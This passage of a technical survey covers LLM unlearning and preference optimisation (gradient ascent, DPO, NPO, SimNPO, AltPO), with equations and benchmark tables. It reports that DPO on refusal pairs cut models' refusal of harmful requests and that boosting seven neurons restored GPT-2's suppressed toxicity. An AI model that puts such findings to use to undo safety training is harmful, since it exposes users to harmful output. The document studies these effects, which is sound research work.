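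On the 1 percent task, Zhang and colleagues found that GA with a retain loss peaked at the sixth step and then declined, as GA alone did. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) also found that the model lost much of its utility on TOFU under gradient difference. Replacing the ascent term with a hinge loss largely prevented this, which is good evidence that the ascent term caused the drop.

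Even without a collapse, the combined loss leads somewhere other than the retrained model. For the two one-weight losses, its minimum is at

*w* = (2 − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0 this gives 2, the retrained model. With ρ = 0.5 it gives 3, and for ρ ≥ 1 there is no minimum. Zhao and colleagues derive the same kind of gap for linear regression in general. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found a worse case in logistic regression, where for some sizes of forget set the combined loss moves the model away from the retrained one from the first step, so stopping early cannot help.

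A small ρ can keep the gap tiny. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on image models, methods with a retain loss had solutions within a KL divergence of 10⁻⁵ of the retrained model, while GA alone ended at a divergence of 0.7 to 3. But the researchers found these solutions by starting from the retrained model. A developer has to start from the original model, which can lead to a different solution.

The retain loss also gives the most protection to the material it covers. Qiu and colleagues note that unlearning with GA often spreads beyond the forget set. In one of Maini and colleagues' runs with gradient difference, answers about retained authors deteriorated sharply, those about real authors less so, and those about world facts hardly at all.

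### Staying close to the original model

Another repair replaces the retain loss with a KL term like the one Marek and colleagues used for replay, here measured on retained text. The retain loss depends only on the probability of the token that comes next, while the KL term depends on the probabilities of all possible tokens. Maini and colleagues use KL(original ‖ new), and Wang and colleagues use the reverse direction. Wang and colleagues compared the two losses using the G-effect and found that the KL term protected other knowledge more strongly, though they tested both with a different unlearning loss.

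The KL term doesn't bound the ascent loss either. It also keeps the model close to a version that had learned the forget set, which can preserve traces of that set wherever they affect predictions on retained text.

Other fixes change gradient ascent (GA) itself. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) adds training on safe answers, which partly redirects the updates. Wang and colleagues instead multiply each token's term in the loss by *p*^α, so the push fades once a token is forgotten. With α = 1, and treating the weight as fixed at each step, the push is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.0099 at both *p* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01. They compared this weighted GA with ordinary GA on TOFU, adding a KL term to both. Each cell gives model utility, then forget quality.

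| Model and task | Utility before | GA + KL | Weighted GA + KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, 1% | 0.52 | 0.38 / 0.58 | 0.52 / 0.58 |
| Phi-1.5, 5% | 0.52 | 0 / below 0.001 | 0.51 / 0.27 |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | 0.52 | 0 / below 0.001 | 0.52 / below 0.001 |
| Llama-2-7B, 1% | 0.63 | 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.65 / 0.92 |
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | 0.63 | 0 / below 0.001 | 0.64 / below 0.001 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | 0.63 | 0 / below 0.001 | 0.62 / below 0.001 |

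The KL term alone did not prevent collapse on the larger tasks, but with the weights, utility stayed close to its starting value. This supports the view that GA does most of its damage by continuing to train against answers it has already removed. Forget quality was still poor in three of the four larger tests. On Llama's 5 percent task, a measure of how easily the original answers can be extracted fell from 0.77 to 0.005, but the forget-quality test easily distinguished the model from the retrained one. Wang and colleagues had aimed to remove as much of the targeted knowledge as possible, which can make a model less likely to give the answers than one that never saw the data.

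## Direct preference optimisation and the falling probability of preferred answers

Gradient ascent pushes a model away from certain answers without pushing it towards others. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, pushing the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. Developers mainly use it to make models more helpful and less harmful, though some researchers have tried it for unlearning. However, the preferred answer often becomes less likely during training. In one experiment, two chat models trained this way to refuse harmful requests ended up refusing far fewer of them.

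### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual RL objective with a KL penalty. Its best solution, π, is the reference model π_ref reweighted by exp(*r*/β) and rescaled, and solving this for the reward *r* gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β · log [π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] + β · log *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) is the rescaling factor for prompt *x*. Computing it would mean adding up a term for every possible answer. The researchers avoid this with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which a person prefers answer *y*⁺ to answer *y*⁻ with probability σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^−*t*). Both rewards contain the same *Z*(*x*), so it cancels.

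The DPO loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs:

*L* = −E[log σ(β · (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))]

Here Δ⁺ = log π(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log π_ref(*y*⁺ | *x*) is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability since training began, and Δ⁻ is the same for the rejected answer. Both start at zero, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. Its gradient is

∇*L* = −β · E[σ(β · (Δ⁻ − Δ⁺)) · (∇log π(*y*⁺ | *x*) − ∇log π(*y*⁻ | *x*))]

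A gradient-descent step therefore pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down with equal weight. The weight starts at 0.5, approaches 1 if the model shifts towards the rejected answer, and falls towards 0 as the gap widens in the preferred answer's favour. Gradient ascent has no weight that shrinks in this way. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of DPO without the weight can make the model degenerate.

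β sets how soon the push fades. If the gap has grown by 14, the weight is 0.2 when β is 0.1 and only 0.001 when β is 0.5. A larger β thus keeps the model closer to the reference.

### When only the gap counts

The loss depends on Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ only through their difference. Suppose training lowers the preferred answer's log-probability by 4 and the rejected answer's by 18. The gap widens by 14, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22, yet the preferred answer becomes about 55 (e⁴) times less likely. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer's log-probability had risen by 4 and the rejected answer's had fallen by 10.

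Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for when the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls even as the loss goes down. The lost probability must go to other answers. Displacement is benign if those answers are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. DPO has improved many models' ability to follow instructions, so displacement is probably often benign.

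To find how simple a setup could still lower the preferred answer's probability, the researchers trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
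|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | forms of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | forms of "no", "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | forms of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

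When the preferred and rejected words had opposite meanings, the probability lost by the preferred word went to other spellings of it, such as the same word with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, some of the lost probability went to words that meant the opposite.

The cause is that a model computes each token's logit by multiplying its internal activity by that token's output embedding. In a simplified example where each embedding is a single number, "Never" could be −2, "No" −1 and "Yes" 1. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the activity in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is −1 − (−2) = 1. Increasing the activity by 1 changes the logit of "Yes" by +1, "No" by −1 and "Never" by −2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but subtracting the embeddings of two similar words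 still cancels the part they share.

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, many training examples, long answers, or the SFT that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary, since displacement also occurred with one prompt, one-word answers and no initial SFT.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises another argument that the probability of preferred answers must fall. The argument holds only if those answers are typical of the reference model, as they may be after SFT on them. If answers are sampled from the reference model, the average of log(π/π_ref) over them equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which can't be positive. Any change to the model therefore lowers the log-probability of the reference model's answers on average. But this average includes both preferred and rejected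 answers, so if the preferred ones aren't typical, they could gain probability while the rejected ones lose it.

### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues' analysis points to the similarity between the model's internal activity on the two answers. Let *H*⁺ be the sum of the final-layer activity that predicts each token of the preferred answer, and *H*⁻ the same for the rejected one. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

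CHES = *H*⁺ · *H*⁻ − ‖*H*⁺‖²

If *H*⁺ is (1, 0) and *H*⁻ is (2, 1), the score is 2 − 1 = 1. If *H*⁻ is (0, 1) instead, the score is −1. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability, because lowering the rejected answer's probability then also lowers the preferred answer's. Scoring a dataset takes one pass through the model and no training.

To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in two public preference datasets, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. The preferred answers lost probability in the highest-scoring groups and gained it in the lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a measure proposed in earlier work, did not predict displacement.

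Pairs whose rejected answer is longer than the preferred one often have high scores, because a longer answer adds more terms to *H*⁻. Razin and colleagues therefore adjusted the score for length before using it to select data.

### Training to refuse, and refusing less

The main experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two answers to every request. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the better one.

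After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The rates fell similarly on held-out requests. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites one case in which Gemma, asked how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, refused before the training and could comply after it.

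In more than 70 percent of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair is like training a model to prefer "No" over "Never": it lowers the probability of one refusal and, with it, of refusals in general. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of harmful answers, reduced refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset.

This failure differs from the loss of refusals after fine-tuning on harmless instructions, because the training data here were all about refusing and the loss function itself allowed the damage. A developer watching the training loss would have seen it fall steadily.

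### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) examines where the lost probability goes. When gradient ascent acts directly on the logits, a step of size η lowers the logit of the unwanted answer by η · (1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability. It raises the logit of every other answer by η times that answer's probability, so the most likely of these gains the most. The table gives a worked example with four answers and η = 1.

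| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D, whose probability was only 0.01, raises A's probability by 0.10. Most of that gain comes from B and C, which the step did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Pushing down A, the most likely answer, raises all three others instead. Squeezing is therefore worst when the unwanted answer is already unlikely and one other answer dominates. Ren and Sutherland proved that the effect exists in logistic regression. A language model is more complicated because its answers consist of many tokens and DPO also pushes the preferred answer up.

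The researchers trained small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected ones. All of these fell during DPO. To find what was rising, the researchers took the model's most probable token at each position in the preferred answers. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, a larger gain than the preferred answers had made during SFT, from −130 to −90.

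DPO reinforces whatever the model was already most likely to write, whether or not it makes a good answer. This may explain why some models start to repeat phrases after long preference training.

Squeezing may also explain why DPO tends to work better on-policy. A model being trained often assigns low probability to answers that people or other models wrote, but not to its own. But on-policy data are not enough to prevent harm, which occurred in the refusal experiment even though the models had written both answers themselves. Their rejected answers became less likely as training went on, which would have made the models more prone to squeezing.

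DPO's fading weight, which should limit the effect, often fails to suppress the push on "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability, according to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025). The paper attributes the problem to this unregulated push rather than to preference training itself. *SPS* (2026) argues that squeezing also occurs in GRPO, where it concentrates probability on already dominant tokens, making the model less likely to discover better ways to reason. This could be one reason the range of problems a model can solve sometimes narrows during RL.

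### Remedies and the evidence for them

One remedy is to add an SFT term, −λ · log π(*y*⁺ | *x*), to the loss to penalise any fall in the preferred answer's probability. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals.

Removing the pairs with high CHES scores raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. The researchers kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores and trained on them with ordinary DPO. Keeping up to 15 percent gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85 percent of the data is a serious drawback where pairs are expensive. In this experiment the score mostly picked out pairs with two answers of the same kind, so dropping all such pairs without using the score might have worked nearly as well. Training on a separate, human-labelled set of pairs with clearly different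 answers also avoided displacement.

DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the gap whenever the preferred answer falls below its original probability:

gap = Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ − λ · max(0, −Δ⁺)

In the example with falls of 4 and 18, setting λ to 5 turns the gap of 14 into −6. With β = 0.1, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.04, so such a change no longer lowers the loss. While the penalty is active, it pushes in the same direction as an SFT term on the preferred answer, so Razin and colleagues' result for the SFT term is indirect evidence for the penalty.

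DPO-Positive did less well in a direct test, though the test concerned a different problem. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a toy model that has one adjustable weight and chooses among three answers. When some comparisons were more common in the data than others, DPO, its variant IPO and DPO-Positive all made the model rank the answers wrongly and lowered its average reward. When all three comparisons were equally common, DPO raised the reward. Keeping the probability of the preferred answer high therefore doesn't guarantee that the model learns the right preferences.

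Ren and Sutherland's own remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so lowering their probability during DPO causes less squeezing. Two other models compared the results with those of the usual procedure, and the table gives the share of comparisons that the new procedure won.

| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge (%) | Claude as judge (%) |
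|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

Before DPO, the new procedure was slightly worse, as expected after training on rejected answers. After DPO, it was better, by a margin that varied between judges.

Papers from 2026 propose different explanations and remedies for displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* attributes it to DPO's implicit reward not being normalised over answers outside the data, and adds a term that conserves the total probability of each pair. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the downward push on rejected answers that are already unlikely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* finds that this push grows fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply, and uses an optimiser that avoids sharp curvature. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions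 of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the measure of distance from the reference model.

### The alignment tax

Training a model to behave as people prefer can also weaken its prior capabilities, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. For example, InstructGPT's benchmark scores dropped after this kind of training.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured a similar side effect of DPO. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on about 24,600 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia text. Toxicity is the average score that a classifier gives the model's output on prompts chosen to provoke abuse. Loss is measured per token on Wikipedia text, and overlap measures how closely the model's continuations match the real ones.

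| Model | Toxicity | Loss | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 3.08 → 3.15 | 0.193 → 0.195 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 1.94 → 2.69 | 0.225 → 0.221 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 4.61 → 5.15 | 0.231 → 0.228 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 1.76 → 2.01 | 0.221 → 0.223 |

Llama's rise of 0.75 means that it gave the tokens of ordinary text less than half their former probability on average. Overlap hardly changed in any model. Squeezing could produce both results, since a more concentrated distribution may keep the same most likely tokens while giving less probability to the many others that occur in real text.

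The tax may be avoidable. Yang and colleagues also edited the activity of Llama's neurons directly, without training. At the same toxicity of 0.241, the loss was only 1.96, though overlap fell to 0.196. Harmon and colleagues note that other researchers average the weights from before and after preference training to balance the two aims, although merging failed in their own tests.

### SFT and DPO in sequence

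Developers usually run SFT before DPO, and someone who later fine-tunes the finished chat model adds another round of SFT. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that each stage partly undoes the one before. DPO's reference model does not prevent this, because DPO keeps the model close to the reference only on the prompts in the preference pairs, and the SFT data contains different prompts.

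For a simplified model, they prove that some combinations of datasets leave sequential training a fixed distance from the best compromise between the two losses, however long each stage lasts. If training instead switches between the losses at random, the distance shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. The proof shows only that such combinations exist, so typical datasets may not behave this way.

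Their experiments with Llama-3-8B used instructions from Alpaca for SFT and human preference pairs for DPO. They compared sequential training with three ways of combining the losses. At each step, the first computes both losses, ALRIGHT picks one at random, and MAXRIGHT picks whichever is further from its best achievable value. Each cell gives results for a mostly SFT, an even and a mostly DPO mixture. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the one in the dataset.

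| Method | MMLU (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 73.2 / 72.8 / 72.7 | 57.2 / 65.6 / 59.4 |
| Both at every step | 73.5 / 73.4 / 72.3 | 81.9 / 84.2 / 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 72.7 / 75.5 | 88.3 / 85.8 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 73.4 / 74.2 | 86.6 / 86.1 / 83.8 |

The differences on MMLU were small and inconsistent, while the win rates rose by 19 to 31 points. Interference between the stages therefore damaged the way the model answered much more than its knowledge. Computing both losses at every step increased training time by up to 58 percent, whereas the two alternating methods added little.

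The last stage had a disproportionate influence. A smaller model trained with five rounds of DPO and then only one of SFT still favoured the SFT data. A lower learning rate in the last stage might also reduce the interference, as it reduced forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' SFT runs.

### Toxicity bypassed

A model that stops producing something may still be able to produce it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared the internals of GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO cut its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Each neuron in the feed-forward layers adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds to the input. Some of these vectors make insults and swear words more likely.

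DPO left those vectors and every other weight in the network almost unchanged. But many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the network's internal activity, which no longer set off the toxic neurons. When the researchers made seven of these neurons ten times as sensitive, toxicity returned to 0.458 with no loss of fluency. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text rather than removed it.

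Yang and colleagues found this account of the mechanism incomplete. They set the activations of each pretrained model's toxic neurons to their post-DPO values and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17 percent in Mistral, and about 3 percent or less in Llama and Gemma. DPO made slightly more than half of all neurons push the output less towards toxicity and the rest push it more. The net reduction came from small shifts across the whole network, including stronger activations in neurons that counteract toxicity.

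The correction supports Lee and colleagues' broader conclusion, because the weights barely changed in the larger models either. But their reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because making toxic neurons ten times as sensitive might make even the original GPT-2 more toxic. The intervention would then be adding toxicity as well as restoring it.

### Preferring "I don't know"

To use DPO for unlearning, developers treat the original answer to each question in the forget set as the rejected answer. The preferred answer is a stock phrase such as "I'm not sure" or "I don't have that information", two of the templates that *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists. For a question about an invented author's birthplace, training makes the stock phrase more likely relative to the name of the city.

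This avoids the worst failure of gradient ascent. In a small classification test by Zhang and colleagues, the model trained using DPO with a retain loss settled into a stable state, while the one trained using gradient ascent kept drifting away from the retrained model. On TOFU, however, DPO never reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the 5 and 10 percent tasks. The models also showed what the researchers call "excessive ignorance", answering even commonsense questions with "I don't know" or similar replies.

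*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) explains why a model trained to answer questions in the forget set with a stock phrase, such as "I don't know", also starts using it on questions in the retain set. The questions in the two sets look much the same, so a model that learns to say "I don't know" when asked where one author was born will tend to say it about other authors. An ordinary retain loss rewards the right answers but does not specifically penalise the stock phrase. The paper therefore adds an "answer preservation" loss, which trains the model to favour the original answer over the stock phrase on retained questions.

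Even without this side effect, "I don't know" is the wrong target if the aim is to match the retrained model. A model that never saw a particular TOFU author, but learned how to answer such questions from examples about the others, will confidently name a plausible city. Zhang and colleagues accept that refusals may be good enough for someone who only wants to keep certain content out of a model's answers.

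The wording also matters in models that reason before they answer. *R-TOFU* (2025) compared three kinds of "I don't know" response for such models on the 1 percent task, scoring each by an average of forgetting and retained ability. A flat refusal within the reasoning scored 0.48, changing only the final answer scored 0.56, and reasoning that led plausibly to uncertainty scored 0.60. The suggested reason is that coherent reasoning ending in uncertainty makes it harder for the model to reconstruct the forgotten answer.

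### Can preference pairs protect earlier behaviour?

Preference pairs could in principle serve consolidation as well as unlearning, with the model's old answer as the preferred one and an unwanted new answer as the rejected one. The answer preservation loss works this way, but it protects only against the spread of a stock phrase.

Fernando and colleagues' results are the best evidence that preference pairs can preserve behaviour through other training. When pairs kept appearing during SFT, the model kept the preferences it had learned from them. This is replay applied to preference data, and the small changes on MMLU give no sign that it protected anything else.

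Other evidence counts against a general protective effect. In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment, SimPO, which trains on pairs without a reference model, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Likelihood displacement is another reason for doubt, because a model can lower the DPO loss while its old answers become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected answers falls faster. The KL term that Marek and colleagues used for replay avoids this problem because it penalises any change in the model's predictions on the old text.

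## Negative preference optimisation

To unlearn an answer with DPO, a developer must supply another answer for the model to prefer. The usual choice is "I don't know", which the model then also gives to questions it should still answer. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses only the rejected answer. Like gradient ascent (GA), it lowers that answer's probability, but its updates get smaller as the answer becomes less likely.

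### From DPO to NPO

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(β · (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)). A forget set contains only answers to reject, so Zhang and colleagues drop Δ⁺. Let *r* be the forgotten answer's current probability divided by its probability in the reference model, which here is the model before unlearning. Then Δ⁻ is log *r*, and with a scaling factor of 2/β the loss becomes

*L*_NPO = −(2/β) · E[log σ(−β · log *r*)] = (2/β) · E[log(1 + *r*^β)]

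This loss approaches zero as *r* does and can't fall any further, whereas the GA loss has no lower limit. Its gradient is

∇*L*_NPO = E[*W* · ∇log π(*y* | *x*)], with *W* = 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β)

Without *W*, this would be the GA gradient. At the start, *r* and *W* are both 1, so the first step is identical to a GA step. After that, β (the inverse temperature) sets how quickly *W* shrinks.

| Probability relative to the original (*r*) | *W*, β = 1 | *W*, β = 0.5 | *W*, β = 0.1 |
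|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.020 | 0.57 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.00002 | 0.18 |

With a small β, NPO therefore behaves like GA for longer, and the two methods coincide as β approaches zero. Near that limit, log(1 + *r*^β) is approximately log 2 + (β/2) · log *r*, so the NPO loss is a constant plus log *r*, and its gradient is the same as GA's.

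Researchers often set β to 0.1, as in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026). This value is less extreme than the table suggests, because *r* is measured over the whole answer. If every token in a 20-token answer becomes half as likely, *r* is about one in a million and *W* is 0.4. For a 60-token answer with the same change per token, *W* is 0.03.

### Linear and logarithmic drift

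Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under GA, but only logarithmically under NPO. Roughly, this is because *W* is about 2*r*^β once *r* is small, so each fall in log *r* makes the next update smaller. Ten times as many steps take GA ten times as far, but under NPO they lower log *r* by only a further 2.3/β, which is 2.3 when β is 1 and 23 when β is 0.1.

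The theorem applies to logistic regression with two classes. It assumes that the forget examples are nearly orthogonal, so that a step on one hardly affects the others, and that there are no more forget examples than model weights. It also limits the step size and the size of the examples. A language model's answers share grammar and vocabulary, so they probably don't meet the orthogonality condition. The theorem shows only that NPO's drift becomes very slow, not that it stops.

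### Results on TOFU

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on Llama-2-7B-Chat, alone and with a retain loss or a KL term. On TOFU's 1 percent task, all three versions reached near-perfect forget quality. On the 5 percent task, only NPO methods passed the forget quality threshold of 0.05. On the 10 percent task, only NPO with a retain loss passed while preserving most of the model's utility.

These comparisons used each method's best epoch, which a developer could not identify without a retrained model. The choice of epoch matters less for NPO than for GA, because NPO's forget quality levelled off after several epochs instead of collapsing.

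On the 10 percent task, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved utility, as expected, but surprisingly it also improved forget quality. At a weight of 5, utility was higher still, but forget quality had fallen. The researchers suggest that the retain loss preserves the style of TOFU answers while NPO removes the facts. The model then gives fluent answers with wrong details, much as a retrained model does. Too high a weight leaves the NPO term with too little influence.

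The same method also passed with 20 or 30 percent of the authors in the forget set. At 50 percent, its forget quality was only about 0.001, but raising the weight of the retain loss to 5 brought it above 0.05. At 90 percent, a weight of 12 also brought it above 0.05. Utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases.

These large tasks show how stable NPO can be, but they are not realistic uses for it. Removing 90 percent of the authors leaves only 20. Retraining took five passes over those 20, while unlearning took ten passes over the other 180, or 18 times as much data before counting the retain loss. The test of forget quality used at most 300 questions, so it did not become stricter as the forget set grew.

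Later groups confirmed that NPO can pass the test, though their scores varied widely. On the 5 percent task with the same model, NPO with a retain loss had a forget quality of 0.79 in *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and 0.24 in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024). In Fan and colleagues' study, overall utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.57, but the overlap between the model's answers about retained authors and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.47. Higher scores on real authors and world facts partly offset this drop in the overall utility score.

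### Bias from the reference model

NPO measures progress by how far an answer's probability has fallen from its original value. Fan and colleagues, who include three of NPO's four inventors, argue that this is a poor guide because the model has learned some answers much better than others. Suppose it originally gave one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.01. With β = 1, *W* falls to 0.02 for each answer when its probability is 100 times lower, at 0.009 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. The model may have barely learned the second answer, yet NPO reduces its probability by the same factor.

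Their evidence is mixed. When they divided the 5 percent forget set by answer length, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 for the shorter half and 0.81 for the longer half. Both are far above the threshold, so the difference means little. The stronger evidence is that forget quality was close to zero for the answers the model had memorised best. They also note that *W* is close to 1 for every answer early in training, so NPO initially behaves like GA, and the model can lose much of its utility before the weighting takes effect.

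Their alternative, SimNPO, removes the reference model and adjusts for the answer's length |*y*| in tokens:

*L*_SimNPO = −(2/β) · E[log σ(−(β/|*y*|) · log π(*y* | *x*) − γ)]

The margin γ is usually 0. If *q* is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, SimNPO multiplies the GA gradient by

*W*′ = (1/|*y*|) · 2*q*^β / (1 + *q*^β)

With β = 4.5, a typical setting, the second factor is 0.98 for a well-memorised answer with *q* = 0.99 and 0.08 for an answer with *q* = 0.5. From the first step, SimNPO therefore concentrates on the better-known answers.

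To test this in a controlled setting, the researchers trained GPT-2 on artificial sequences and then made it forget two groups of them. When one group had 20 symbols per sequence and the other had 5, NPO damaged the material the model was meant to retain more than SimNPO did for equal forgetting of the short sequences.

On TOFU's 5 percent task, SimNPO improved forget quality from 0.79 to 0.99 and utility from 0.57 to 0.58, but these gains are too small to show a clear advantage. The difference was larger on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and Harry Potter books. Unlearning the books lowered the score on retained knowledge from 67.0 to 48.3 with SimNPO and to 23.7 with NPO. For the news articles, the scores were almost equal, at 39.7 with SimNPO and 37.6 with NPO.

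Other researchers disagree about SimNPO's effect on utility. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that SimNPO badly reduced utility even with a retain loss, because nothing in the forget loss limits how far the model moves from the original. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly all its utility when it unlearned 10 percent of the authors in TOFU with SimNPO, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.73 before. But SimNPO scored only 0.18 for forgetting, while NPO and the retrained model both scored 0.57. Different settings could explain the conflict, since weaker unlearning preserves more utility and forgets less.

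### Forgetting only some of the words

Both NPO and SimNPO lower the probability of the whole answer, including words that carry no private information. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, separate the unwanted words from the general ones. They either ask ChatGPT-4 to mark the unwanted words or hide each word in turn and have DistilBERT, a small language model, guess it. Words that DistilBERT guesses correctly count as general.

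Applying NPO only to the unwanted words did not prevent a large loss of utility. In a test on the 5 percent task, utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11 with ordinary NPO and by 74 percent with the selective version. The loss on general words rose even though NPO no longer targeted them, as one would expect when words share weights. Adding ordinary training on the general words slowed the decline considerably.

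Zhou and colleagues then replaced NPO's probabilities with logits. A model can make a token less likely by raising the logits of all the others, which distorts its predictions more widely. Their loss instead rewards lowering the unwanted token's own logit:

*L* = −(2/β) · E[log σ(β · (*z*_ref − *z*))]

where *z* is the average logit of the unwanted tokens and *z*_ref is its value in the original model. Together with the training on general words, this reached about the same forget quality as NPO with much higher utility. In principle the loss has a loophole, because lowering every logit by the same amount would reduce it without changing any probability.

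### Supplying another answer

NPO trains a model to avoid certain answers without providing replacements. Mekala and colleagues found that models trained this way often produced nonsense or contradicted the question, for instance by changing the name of the author it asked about. The forget quality metric doesn't detect these failures because it compares the probabilities of prewritten sentences rather than evaluating the text the model generates.

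The researchers therefore asked GPT-4o mini whether each answer about a forgotten author was sensible and consistent with the question. On the 10 percent task, every answer from the retrained model passed. The paper reports NPO pass rates of 20 percent in its main comparison and 52 percent in a later one, without explaining the difference. Either figure undermines the claim that NPO imitates a retrained model.

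Alternate preference optimisation (AltPO) returns to the full DPO loss with a different preferred answer. The model generates five plausible replacements for each original answer, such as other birthplaces, and is trained to prefer these to the original. The table compares AltPO with variants that leave out or change parts of the method, all on the 10 percent task.

| Training on the forget set | Forget quality | Sensible answers (%) |
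|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.68 | 52 |
| DPO, "I don't know" preferred | 0.37 | 65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 88 |
| AltPO without the push against the original | below 0.001 | 95 |
| SFT on invented answers, GA on the original | 0.14 | 49 |

Learning new answers did not make the model forget the old ones, so training also had to lower the probability of the old answers. The DPO loss did this better than gradient ascent (GA).

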